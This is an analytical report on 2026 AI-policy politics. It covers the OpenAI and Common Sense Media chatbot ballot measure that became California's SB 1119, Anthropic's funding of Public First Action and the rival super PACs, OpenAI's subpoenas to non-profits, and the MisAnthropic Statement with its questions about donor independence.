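Steyer defended the deal by saying he would use whatever route put protections into law. A ballot measure could bypass a governor who had already vetoed one bill, but only if voters approved it. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure about gig workers. OpenAI could have paid for a similar campaign against Common Sense Media, and voters facing two chatbot measures might have chosen the weaker one by mistake. Common Sense Media could reasonably prefer a moderate law with OpenAI's support to a strong measure that might lose.

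Steyer also hoped the measure would pressure the legislature. He told Axios that "in an ideal world" lawmakers would pass something similar quickly and save the cost of a campaign.

Other child-safety campaigners disliked both the text and how OpenAI and Common Sense Media had agreed on it. In February, CITED and another group, Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers in a letter, published by Common Cause (2026), that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. Bennett complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out groups that had worked with Common Sense Media on earlier bills. He also questioned the tactics. Campaigners normally propose something very strong and then bargain it down in the legislature, he said, but Common Sense Media had made its main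 concessions before the legislative process began. In its reply, Common Sense Media did not directly address the letter's criticisms but repeated that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

In March a broader coalition wrote to OpenAI and asked it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure protected "OpenAI, not children". The coalition said that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and that by the company's own count more than a million people a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT. It wrote that a company with such a history should not write the rules.

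EPIC was right about the narrow definition of harm and about lawsuits, but it went too far in suggesting that children would gain nothing. The measure would have added age checks, audits and parental controls that SB 243 did not require. The coalition's objection to who wrote the rules is harder to answer, because it applies even if the rules are good. If a company helps draft a law it will have to obey, outsiders cannot tell which clauses were left out because the company disliked them.

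There were also reports that people seeking support for the measure approached child-safety groups without disclosing OpenAI's role. There is little evidence for this. EPIC's account of the coalition's letter does not mention it, and OpenAI's support was already public because the headline of the January announcement named the company. Individual messages could still have been misleading, particularly if they mentioned only a coalition of parents and not who was funding it.

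### How SB 1119 replaced the ballot measure

The measure never reached the voters. By 1 July 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI had "halted the effort", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for state legislators. The committee mentions the coalition's criticism just before this but does not say it was the reason. Steyer had also said he would prefer the legislature to act, and in April several committees had approved two similar bills: SB 1119, by Padilla, and AB 2023, by Buffy Wicks and AB 1064's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

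The committee describes both bills as attempts to build on the ballot measure's framework. The final text of SB 1119 kept the measure's risk assessments, published safety policies, crisis protocols, parental controls and independent audits. It also copied some clauses almost word for word, such as one against chatbots asking children for gifts or purchases to keep a relationship going.

But the legislature restored much of what Common Sense Media had conceded. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires companies to consider severe psychological or emotional harm. Chatbots may not express any romantic interest in a child, sexual or otherwise. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Families can sue for actual harm, though a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress.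 The law did not bring back AB 1064's ban on chatbots that might foreseeably misbehave.

This outcome partly supports both sides of the argument over the deal. The critics were right that a stronger law could pass. Newsom had promised a new bill before the deal, so California would probably have legislated in 2026 without the deal. However, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had supplied a draft that legislators found useful, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to fight a bill modelled on a measure it had sponsored. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which had not sponsored the measure, opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it.

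Legislators weakened the bill over the summer. The July version allowed punitive damages and required annual audits, but the final law does not explicitly do either. The July version would also have required companies to alert a connected parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. Under the final law, if a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the company may either notify the parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The law requires companies to alert parents only in certain cases, such as when the company knows that a child has already seriously harmed themselves, although Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies must alert parents.

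The rules on memory also became more flexible. In July the default was to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours. The final law turns off memory of past conversations by default, but makes exceptions for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective safeguards. OpenAI had an interest in this because ChatGPT's version for teenagers uses memory. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, Ann O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at the company, praised policymakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature".

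OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to reach Newsom in the last week of August, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*. On Friday 28 August, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter supporting the bill, dated the same day. The timing suggests that the changes made it easier for OpenAI to support the bill, but it does not prove that OpenAI obtained them. Many other companies wanted the same changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly.

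The bill passed on 31 August, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Some of its supporters had wanted it to do more, including Encode, one of the non-profits on which OpenAI had made legal demands during its dispute with Elon Musk. Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, and most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. In its letter, OpenAI had claimed "leadership" on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act as part of its record on child safety, but did not mention that other child-safety groups had asked it to withdraw the measure.

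## Anthropic and Public First Action: company money for political advocacy

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group campaigns on AI policy in general and helps elect candidates, whereas OpenAI and Common Sense Media worked together on a single measure. No other donor on that scale is publicly known, mainly because Public First Action does not have to name its donors.

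### A non-profit and three super PACs

Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, set up Public First Action in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a network that supporters of the AI industry had launched that August. Public First Action's three super PACs do most of its election work. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of an online tracker that uses federal filings, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First, works with both parties.

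Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that between April and June, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First. About three-quarters of that money therefore came through Public First Action, a non-profit that does not name its donors.

Many of the largest named donors work for Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and five other employees gave a total of $2.15 million, including nearly $1 million from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike. These gifts equal about 14% of the $23.3 million that the three super PACs spent on federal races, according to the tracker. They were personal donations, so the conditions on Anthropic's own gifts do not apply to them.

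### What Anthropic said about its gifts

When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift on 12 February, it said the money would support public education and promote safeguards. It mentioned no limit on election spending, and journalists took the gift as money for candidates. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates". Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, in Bloomberg, gave the same impression.

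By May, Anthropic had clarified that the group could not spend the gift on election advertisements. In July, Anthropic wrote that neither gift could go towards influencing any federal, state or local election. The July wording implies that the first gift had this condition from the start, though Anthropic did not state it in February. The condition may well have applied all along, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic has not published the agreements.

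The condition probably did little to restrict the group's election spending, because money from other donors could pay for that. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend $30 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend $20 million of its other money on elections and carry out both plans in full. The group has obeyed the condition, but the gift has still made the election campaign easier to afford. Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from other donors by the end of June, far more than its super PACs had spent.

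It can also be hard to separate public education from electioneering. In July the group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that the project would begin with more than $7 million of advertising featuring four members of Congress, including Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. An advertisement that thanks Donalds for his position on AI may be public education, but it also helps a candidate. Anthropic has not said whether its money could pay for such an advertisement.

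### Anthropic's share of the money

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, slightly under 25% of the total. Its July gift brought its contributions to $40 million and the known total to at least $100 million, so its share was at most 40%. Any money from other donors during the autumn would have lowered that share.

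Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". This fairly describes the money that the public can trace, but most of the money the group has reported came from other donors. The 40% upper limit applies only to the company, however. Anthropic's founders, employees and investors could also have given to the non-profit privately, and nobody outside would know.

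Losing 40% of its income would force Public First Action to cut staff or campaigns, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by refusing Anthropic's money. But Public First Action is less exposed than a group with only one large donor. Before Anthropic's second gift, it had raised three times as much from others as from Anthropic. Neither of Anthropic's announcements mentions a seat on the group's board or a say in its positions.

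### Leading the Future

The opposing network gets its money mostly from technology investors and executives. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also lists the investor Joe Lonsdale and the AI start-up Perplexity. The contest is only roughly OpenAI against Anthropic, as many press reports present it, because the Brockmans gave their own money and the investors gave more.

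Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing "policies that stifle innovation" and the people who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The network wants light national rules on AI that would override state laws.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported funds | At least $100 million | More than $140 million |
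| Spending on 2026 congressional primaries | $23.3 million | $27.4 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $13.2 million for | $8.2 million against |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Non-profit that need not name donors | Public First Action | Build American AI |

The $140 million may include unpaid pledges. Leading the Future announced in February that it had raised more than $125 million, but in June Michigan Public put the figure at more than $75 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

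The two networks were much closer in primary spending than in fundraising. Other safety groups also took part, including Guardrails Alliance, which has support from technology workers and raised $11.7 million. By October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races, according to Curi.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported in February that the network had already spent $1.1 million attacking him. Public First Action's Democratic arm responded by spending $450,000.

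Both sides then spent far more. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, somewhat more than the table shows. By either count, the network that Carson and Stewart founded to resist the industry's money outspent the industry's supporters in this race by at least $5 million.

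Bores, Leading the Future's target, came second in the Democratic primary on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law, the RAISE Act, and also campaigned on AI safety, so the network failed if it wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress.

It is hard to show that either side's money changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). WYSU (2026) reported that the advertising, including some from people trying to defeat Bores, seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field.

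The spending may have mattered more to politicians elsewhere. An expert who spoke to Fortune argued that super PACs spend partly to signal to other candidates. A legislator considering an AI law now knows that it could bring $8 million of attacks, but also that somebody might spend $13 million in response. This is probably the best argument for what Public First did in New York, but it is very hard to test because nobody can count the bills that legislators would otherwise have been too frightened to propose.

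### What the November results can show

The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Leading the Future's candidates did badly in the close races. The most it spent on one of those races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

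But Public First had supported Republicans too, with 28% of the spending that the tracker records, and Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats won in a landslide, so the simplest explanation for these losses is that voters were rejecting Republicans. Both networks also backed Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma and had supported Donalds in Florida.

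Super PACs often quote the share of their candidates who won. This figure can be very misleading, because a network can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who are likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

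The same caution applies to groups that want regulation. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that one such group, Tomorrow Together, won all six races in which it spent money. That record is evidence of the group's influence only if its candidates might otherwise have lost.

Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the general election, spending about $10 million largely on safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Sledge's sources thought the industry had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Public First may have contributed to the industry's avoidance of close races by showing that it would answer attacks. But public anger about data centres and jobs was growing regardless, and the revolt inside OpenAI had cost Leading the Future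 $25 million.

Some evidence suggests that AI mattered to voters. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other issues, including government corruption and the cost of living. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, but that the election result makes strong AI laws much more likely.

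If he is right, Public First Action will get a friendlier Congress without having done much to elect it. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, so the group would still need Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Some of its spending on Republicans may therefore be more useful than its $13 million for Bores, if those Republicans are still in office.

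### Comparing what the group and its donor want

Anthropic listed four priorities in February and said Public First Action would work with politicians who shared them. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gave a list nearly identical to the group's own. It appeared on the day of the announcement, so it may not be independent evidence of what Carson and Stewart would have chosen on their own.

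| Issue | Public First Action's priorities, February 2026 | Anthropic's requests by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | More public information about how frontier companies manage risks | The same, and companies must publish what they find in tests |
| Testing | No specific duty listed; targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks | Compulsory tests for catastrophic risk, with independent evaluation |
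| Export controls | Controls on AI chips | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation |
| State laws | No federal override unless Congress passes stronger safeguards | The same position in February; support for several states' transparency laws |
| Government power to block a model | Not listed | Yes, for models with a serious risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic and Public First Action agree almost completely on the subjects that both lists cover. The main difference is that Anthropic's July requests go further on testing and government power, perhaps only because Anthropic wrote its list five months later, after deciding that transparency was not enough. The difference does not show that Public First Action opposes compulsory testing, and there is no sign of a public dispute between the two over policy.

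Carson's other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also opposes overriding state laws until strong federal rules exist, according to its *Our Priorities*. Carson evidently cares about state laws in more than one role, so he may not have taken that position because of Anthropic's money. ARI also wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent basis in law and to protect whistleblowers at frontier companies. Neither of Anthropic's announcements about its gifts mentions whistleblower protection, which would expose the company to more criticism from its own staff.

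Anthropic and Public First Action were likely to agree anyway, because a donor looks for a group that already shares its views. Public First Action would have shown its independence more convincingly if it had criticised Anthropic even when doing so hurt the group. It had an opportunity in 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. There is no sign that the group objected, but it campaigns mainly about laws and candidates and may not have considered this its job.

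### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that Anthropic is paying for rules that would help its business. They usually point to the cost of compliance. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. The larger company might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

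Anthropic anticipated this criticism, saying that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Exempting other developers is a good answer to the argument about small companies, as long as legislators write the exemption carefully. If they set the threshold too low, or never raise it as computing gets cheaper, the rules could eventually reach the small firms Anthropic says it wants to spare.

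The answer is less convincing on export controls. Tighter controls on chips would hold back Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models and compete with Anthropic for customers. Anthropic can argue that the controls also keep dangerous technology from hostile governments, but it would ask for the same rule whether its motive was security or commercial advantage.

State laws are better evidence for Anthropic's side. A developer that cared only about its costs would probably prefer a single weak national law, which is close to what Leading the Future wants. Anthropic opposes a federal override of state laws unless it includes stronger safeguards, and so accepts that it may face many different state rules. Giving a government the power to block its models would also be a risk for Anthropic. A company could support such a power in the hope that officials would use it mainly on competitors,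 but it could not be sure they would.

### The donors nobody can name

The public can judge Anthropic's interests because Anthropic announced its gifts. At least $60 million of Public First Action's money came from donors whose interests the public can't examine. Some may be philanthropists with no stake in any company. Others could own shares in Anthropic, or in a firm that sells safety tests and would gain customers from the rules.

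The condition on Anthropic's gifts makes this worse in one respect. If Public First Action kept to it, the nearly $10 million it sent to Jobs and Democracy in the spring came entirely from other donors. In that case, Anthropic's money did not pay for the advertisements supporting Bores, and New Yorkers who read that an "Anthropic-backed" group was supporting him did not know the names of most of the people whose money had paid for them.

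Leading the Future has a similar problem with its own non-profit, Build American AI. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, also complained to the election regulator in May that super PACs in the network were hiding payments behind shell companies. Public First Action campaigns for openness in AI companies, so it has a particular reason to be open about its own donors. It could ask anyone who gives more than, say, $1 million to agree to be named.

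## OpenAI's subpoenas and the statement against Anthropic: when groups and companies clash

Nobody has forced Public First Action to name its donors, so it can keep them private. In 2025 OpenAI tried to make several of its critics disclose who funded them. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, arguing that it had strayed from its non-profit mission, and the company used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits.

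OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. In a US federal case, a lawyer for either side can usually issue one without asking a judge first, even to someone outside the dispute. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyer must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Judges can cancel or narrow a subpoena that is irrelevant or too burdensome, and can punish people who ignore a valid one.

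Advocacy groups also have some constitutional protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group, because exposure could frighten members away. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning when private citizens demanded a ballot campaign's internal messages.

### What OpenAI demanded

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names six of the recipients: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena.

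*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In an account quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California transparency bill that Encode was promoting. The legislature was still considering the bill at the time.

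OpenAI also demanded information about money and contacts. Gizmodo reported that the company asked non-profits and researchers for documents about Musk and Meta, both competitors. According to The Decoder, it also wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Tyler Johnston, the project's founder, said the demands also covered every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to.

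### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several organisations had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, which OpenAI found suspicious. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* noted that Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon wanted to know whether the groups had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He told critics that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that it was standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to deliver subpoenas. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

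Part of this is reasonable, since a judge reading an amicus brief has good reason to care whether one of the parties paid for it. FLI did take money from Musk, though in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI.

But OpenAI could have answered its question with a much narrower demand, for payments from Musk or Meta and messages exchanged with them. Calvin's conversations with legislators would have revealed a lot about how OpenAI's opponents were campaigning, but little about Musk unless he was secretly behind SB 53. Some of OpenAI's staff were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career.

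### The groups' denials and costs

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk did not exist. Johnston said The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have been happy to say so if OpenAI had asked. He pointed out that the group had harshly criticised Musk's company xAI, calling OpenAI "saintly in comparison". FLI has also given xAI a failing grade in its AI Safety Index, despite Musk's past donation to FLI.

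A subpoena can harm a group even if it hands over nothing. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the dispute. Without liability insurance, a small charity may have to pay its own lawyers if it is sued, and may struggle to recruit board members. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. Only Johnston's account is public, and the insurers may have had other reasons, but an insurer would have an obvious reason to avoid a tiny group in a dispute with a company as rich as OpenAI.

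The subpoenas' main effects on Encode were lost time and worry. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. The San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity that had challenged the restructuring, accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to slow down or block legal action. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

### What the courts decided

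Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over its private messages. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. If so, OpenAI dropped the demand without asking a judge to enforce it, which suggests it did not badly need the messages or did not expect to win. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's evidence-gathering in the Musk case more generally, but that was not a ruling on its demands to the non-profits.

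There is no sign of a court decision on whether the demands were proper, or of any document showing that Musk or Meta directed the seven groups. OpenAI kept pursuing Musk himself. In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026), Kwon accused Musk of repeatedly trying to take control of the OpenAI non-profit for his own gain. Even if that accusation is true, it does not show that any of the critics worked for him.

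The subpoenas did not silence the best-known recipients. Encode pushed for a stronger children's AI law than OpenAI wanted, and FLI filed a brief in the New York Times's case against the company. Smaller groups may have kept quiet after seeing what happened to Encode, but they would have had little reason to say so publicly.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

An advocacy group started the clash with Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety and many public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

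The Center for AI Safety organised the coalition, although it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" as a signatory. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the Center had led the effort.

Several leaders of advocacy groups signed as individuals, including FLI's chair Max Tegmark, president Anthony Aguirre and head of government affairs Jason Van Beek; MIRI's president Nate Soares; and ControlAI's chief executive Andrea Miotti. Johnston signed too, so he has now been in public conflict with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

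Other signatories want nearly the opposite of what these groups want. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The text contains no policy demand, so someone who wants a ban on superintelligence could sign because they object to Anthropic's speed, and an accelerationist could sign because they object to its lobbying for regulation. This range of views makes it hard to dismiss the signatories as a faction, but it also means they would probably disagree about any bill.

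Frank counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November (*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, 2026), and the Center reported more than 1,000 five days later. Anyone could sign through a form on the website, so the total matters less than who the prominent signatories are.

### How well the charges hold up

The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reported the Center's complaint that Anthropic also presents this work to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose serious risks before selling shares, so the warning alone does not make Anthropic a hypocrite. Whether the rest of its conduct is hypocritical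 depends on an old disagreement. Anthropic thinks the world is safer with a careful company at the front of AI development, while most of the advocacy groups that signed think its presence there makes everyone go faster.

The charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges is correct, since in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. But the word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic defended the change publicly and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered it soon after.

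The signatories also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Their best evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft looked to Hashim like business interests winning out over safety.

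Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was slightly less critical of the draft, which he found stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But the draft would have overridden so many state laws that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. This weakens one of the better arguments for Anthropic's good faith, that the company said it opposed a federal override without stronger safeguards.

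Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill put the company's published policy ideas into legal language for a few offices that had asked what that would look like. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the newest ideas were not ready. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this unconvincing because people normally assume that a company circulating a bill is asking for what is in it. Anthropic then agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

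Some critics of the draft had links to Anthropic's money. Hashim cited Alex Bores, whom Public First Action's network had backed for Congress. Calvin of Encode also objected, and Dario Amodei answered him publicly. Anthropic treated its critic much better than OpenAI had, though Calvin had not joined a lawsuit against Anthropic.

Anthropic's published replies to its critics have been more general. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. At the stock market debut, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Neither remark addresses the dropped promise or the draft bill. *AI #196*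 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei also replied at length on social media to accusations that Anthropic plans to hand power over to AI, a related charge that the signatories did not make explicitly.

### Who did not sign

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said that some safety groups privately agreed with the statement but would not sign it because they feared for their relationships or future funding. If he is right, Anthropic has influence over groups it has never given anything to.

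His claim is plausible, but it comes from one person with an interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot check what people told him in private. He led the campaign for signatures, which looks better if people declined to sign out of fear than if they disagreed with the statement. He has also advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

The website shows about 90 of the signatories' names. They include nobody from Encode or Public First Action, nor FLI's Jaan Tallinn, who owns a large stake in Anthropic. Little can be concluded from these absences. Encode had criticised Anthropic's draft bill only a month earlier, so fear of the company probably doesn't explain its absence. Public First Action has a clear financial reason to stay silent, but it also works with politicians of both parties and may see no benefit in attacking a company that supports some of its bills. Tallinn may be among the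 hundreds of signatories whose names the website doesn't show.

No group appears to have publicly explained why it didn't sign, but a group could have had several honest reasons to refuse. Anthropic has the best overall grade in FLI's AI Safety Index, and singling it out could teach other companies that promising less is safer. Some people share Mowshowitz's view that a company can be the best available and still not good enough, which is hard to express by signing a blunt accusation. Others may not have wanted their names beside those of accelerationists.

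A similar case suggests that such reasons are common. When safety researchers circulated a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, some people who agreed with the ban declined to sign, even though there was no single company to offend. The statement's supporters wrote a long reply to their objections and accepted that some were reasonable.

### Donations from staff and investors

The fear Hendrycks described mostly concerns money that has not arrived yet. The share sale made many Anthropic employees rich on paper, but Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

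| Source | Amount | What is known about safety groups' share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | No figure |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, about $75 billion at the offer valuation | No figure |
| Employees' gifts of shares, which Anthropic matches | No total | No figure |
| Coefficient Giving, whose founders invested early in Anthropic | More than $8 billion to all causes since 2014 | No separate figure |
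| Amodei and five other employees, to Public First's super PACs | $3.15 million | All of it |

Only the last row measures giving to AI safety advocacy, and it is far smaller than the others. The money in the other rows could go largely to global health, animal welfare or scientific research. But safety groups have small budgets, so even a very small part of it would change the field. Just 0.1% of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than Public First Action is known to have raised.

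These gifts could make a group dependent on AI company employees even if it follows a rule against company donations. Suppose three Anthropic employees give a policy group $2 million of its $5 million budget. The group can truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies. But if it publishes a report calling for a halt to Anthropic's training runs, it may offend these donors, and the halt could reduce the value of their remaining shares.

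The group would also have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price if donors had promised it shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but by late November its value had fallen towards $1 trillion. At that level the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, compared with $112 billion at the offer price. A group that had planned its hiring around a gift of shares would have to cut its plans by a third, and it would know that a successful campaign against Anthropic could force further cuts.

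Anthropic's matching of employee donations makes it even harder to separate staff money from company money. When an employee gives shares to a charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own. FLI refuses Anthropic's money but has no clear rule against donations from the company's employees, so it might have to accept half of a matched gift and return the other half. Some employees may give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that later passes the money on. The recipient's records may then name only the fund, so a group could depend on Anthropic's staff without the public being able to tell.

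Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been one of the biggest funders of AI safety work, and it once supported FLI. Its founders, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit that they have not named. Their spokesperson said this would stop them from profiting personally. The move deals with their own conflict of interest, but if the non-profit pays for grants, the amount available will still rise and fall with the value of Anthropic's shares.

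Donors who work at Anthropic or have invested in it don't necessarily want to protect it from criticism. Some employees joined because they were afraid of AI, and may give to a campaign for strict rules because they doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Tallinn has called for a moratorium on training, although it would probably cost him a lot of money. A group with such donors may be freer to criticize the company than it thinks, but it won't know until it publishes something they dislike.

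### Access and jobs

Companies also control access that an advocacy group may need for its work. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but a group needs the company's permission to test a model before release, use it without the normal safeguards or question the engineers. If the company withdraws that permission, the group's next report will be later and less informed than its competitors'. This hardly affects a campaigning organisation such as ControlAI, but it could matter a great deal to a group whose reputation rests on its technical tests.

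Careers may be an even stronger tie, because they affect people individually and do not appear in any organisation's accounts. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Staff at advocacy groups therefore have former colleagues and friends at Anthropic, and some will hope to work there themselves. A junior researcher may decline to sign a statement for that reason, even if her employer has no objection.

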